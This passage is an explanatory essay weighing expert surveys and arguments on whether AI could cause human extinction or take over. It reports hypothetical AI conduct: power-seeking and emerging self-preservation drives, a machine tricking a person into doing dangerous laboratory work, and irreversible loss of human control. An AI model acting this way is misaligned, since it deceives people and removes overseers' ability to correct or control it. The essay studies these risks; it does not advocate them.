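| What makes a fear irrational? | Asimov denied that well-made robots were dangerous. Pinker thinks the evidence is poor. Whitby and Oliver worried that fear would stop useful research. | Evidence about machines for the first two complaints. Evidence about what frightened governments do for the third. |

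Survey estimates of the risk are easy to misread without their definitions. Rosenberg and colleagues counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if people died out, or if the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Permanent machine rule over a large and comfortable human population wouldn't count. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with as much power over people as people have over other species. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The typical sceptic therefore expected something very like a takeover, though several centuries from now. The sceptics' figure of 0.12% is not an estimate of how likely that is.

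Some objections apply only to extinction. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science. He doubts that AI could make a virus that kills everyone, because each step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake ruins the result. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, replies that a clever enough machine could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The work would be just as hard for that person, so Xing's objection still has force. But it doesn't rule out a takeover, because a machine could kill no one and still hold power that people can't take back.

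The sceptics' basic objection to the idea that machines would seek control has hardly changed. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Etzioni's complaint that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". Muehlhauser had already given the usual reply, that a machine could wipe people out as a side effect of pursuing its goal. Ordinary researchers seem undecided. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. In Field's survey, however, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge. Field asked about "sufficiently advanced" AI and gave no date, which may explain the difference.

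The worried side has changed its mind most about timing. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted to start safety work early because it might take decades. Dafoe and Russell also denied predicting anything imminent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had much longer timelines that spring. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists, and their median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. But 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought human-level AI existed already. Because specialists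 disagree about whether it has arrived, its arrival date is a poor test of forecasts, and it is better to watch for particular abilities.

Researchers study dependence on AI less than extinction, and they disagree about how much it matters. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, thinks people are handing over more and more power by delegating decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 risks when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but 20th when specialists rated each risk's severity. The question about concerns covered harm between 2025 and 2030, so an expert who expects dependence to build up over decades had little reason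 to choose it.

People who disagree about the probability may still agree that the fear is reasonable. Two of Rosenberg's sceptics thought the worried group's number was wrong but its alarm was justified. One said that a 1% risk was high. The other saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity, because both were far too high.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the more basic complaint that predictions of doom don't meet the standard of science because nobody can prove or disprove them. This is a little unfair to anyone who predicts extinction within ten years, because they will be proved wrong if humanity survives the decade. But if they are right, nobody will be left to confirm it, so her demand for claims that people can check sooner is sensible. Rosenberg's cruxes are an attempt to supply such claims.

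### Who has something to gain

Researchers on both sides of this dispute have jobs and funding at stake, and there is some evidence that this affects their opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. But Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that company researchers named existential risk about as often as academics did. Grace also found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers. Working for a company seems to affect researchers' views of public worry more than their views of the danger.

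Their employers' public statements are harder to explain by self-interest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Andrew Ng thinks such warnings are partly publicity. But Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, insists in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that the fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sound calmer in public than in private. Coxon gave up a good job, so he is probably sincere, but this doesn't make him a better forecaster. Both accounts could be true, since an executive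 has reasons to impress investors with the technology's power and to reassure customers about its safety.

People who worry about AI also fund much of the research on how worried experts are. Open Philanthropy funded both Grace's survey and Rosenberg's study. Grace answers that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that she adjusts her results, but a foundation can also influence research by choosing which questions to fund. The UCL researchers have commitments too. They work on responsible innovation and public participation, call existential risk "speculative", and conclude that policymakers should concentrate on present harms and hold more dialogue with the public. Each team asked the question that suited its interests, but also published enough detail for others to draw different conclusions from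 its data.

Computer scientists have another professional interest, in being the people others consult. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether computer scientists were best placed to understand the risks of AI, and about as many agreed in companies as in universities and government. Computer scientists may be best placed to judge whether a machine could seek control, but whether people would let it take control depends on voters, companies, armies and courts, which few computer scientists have studied.
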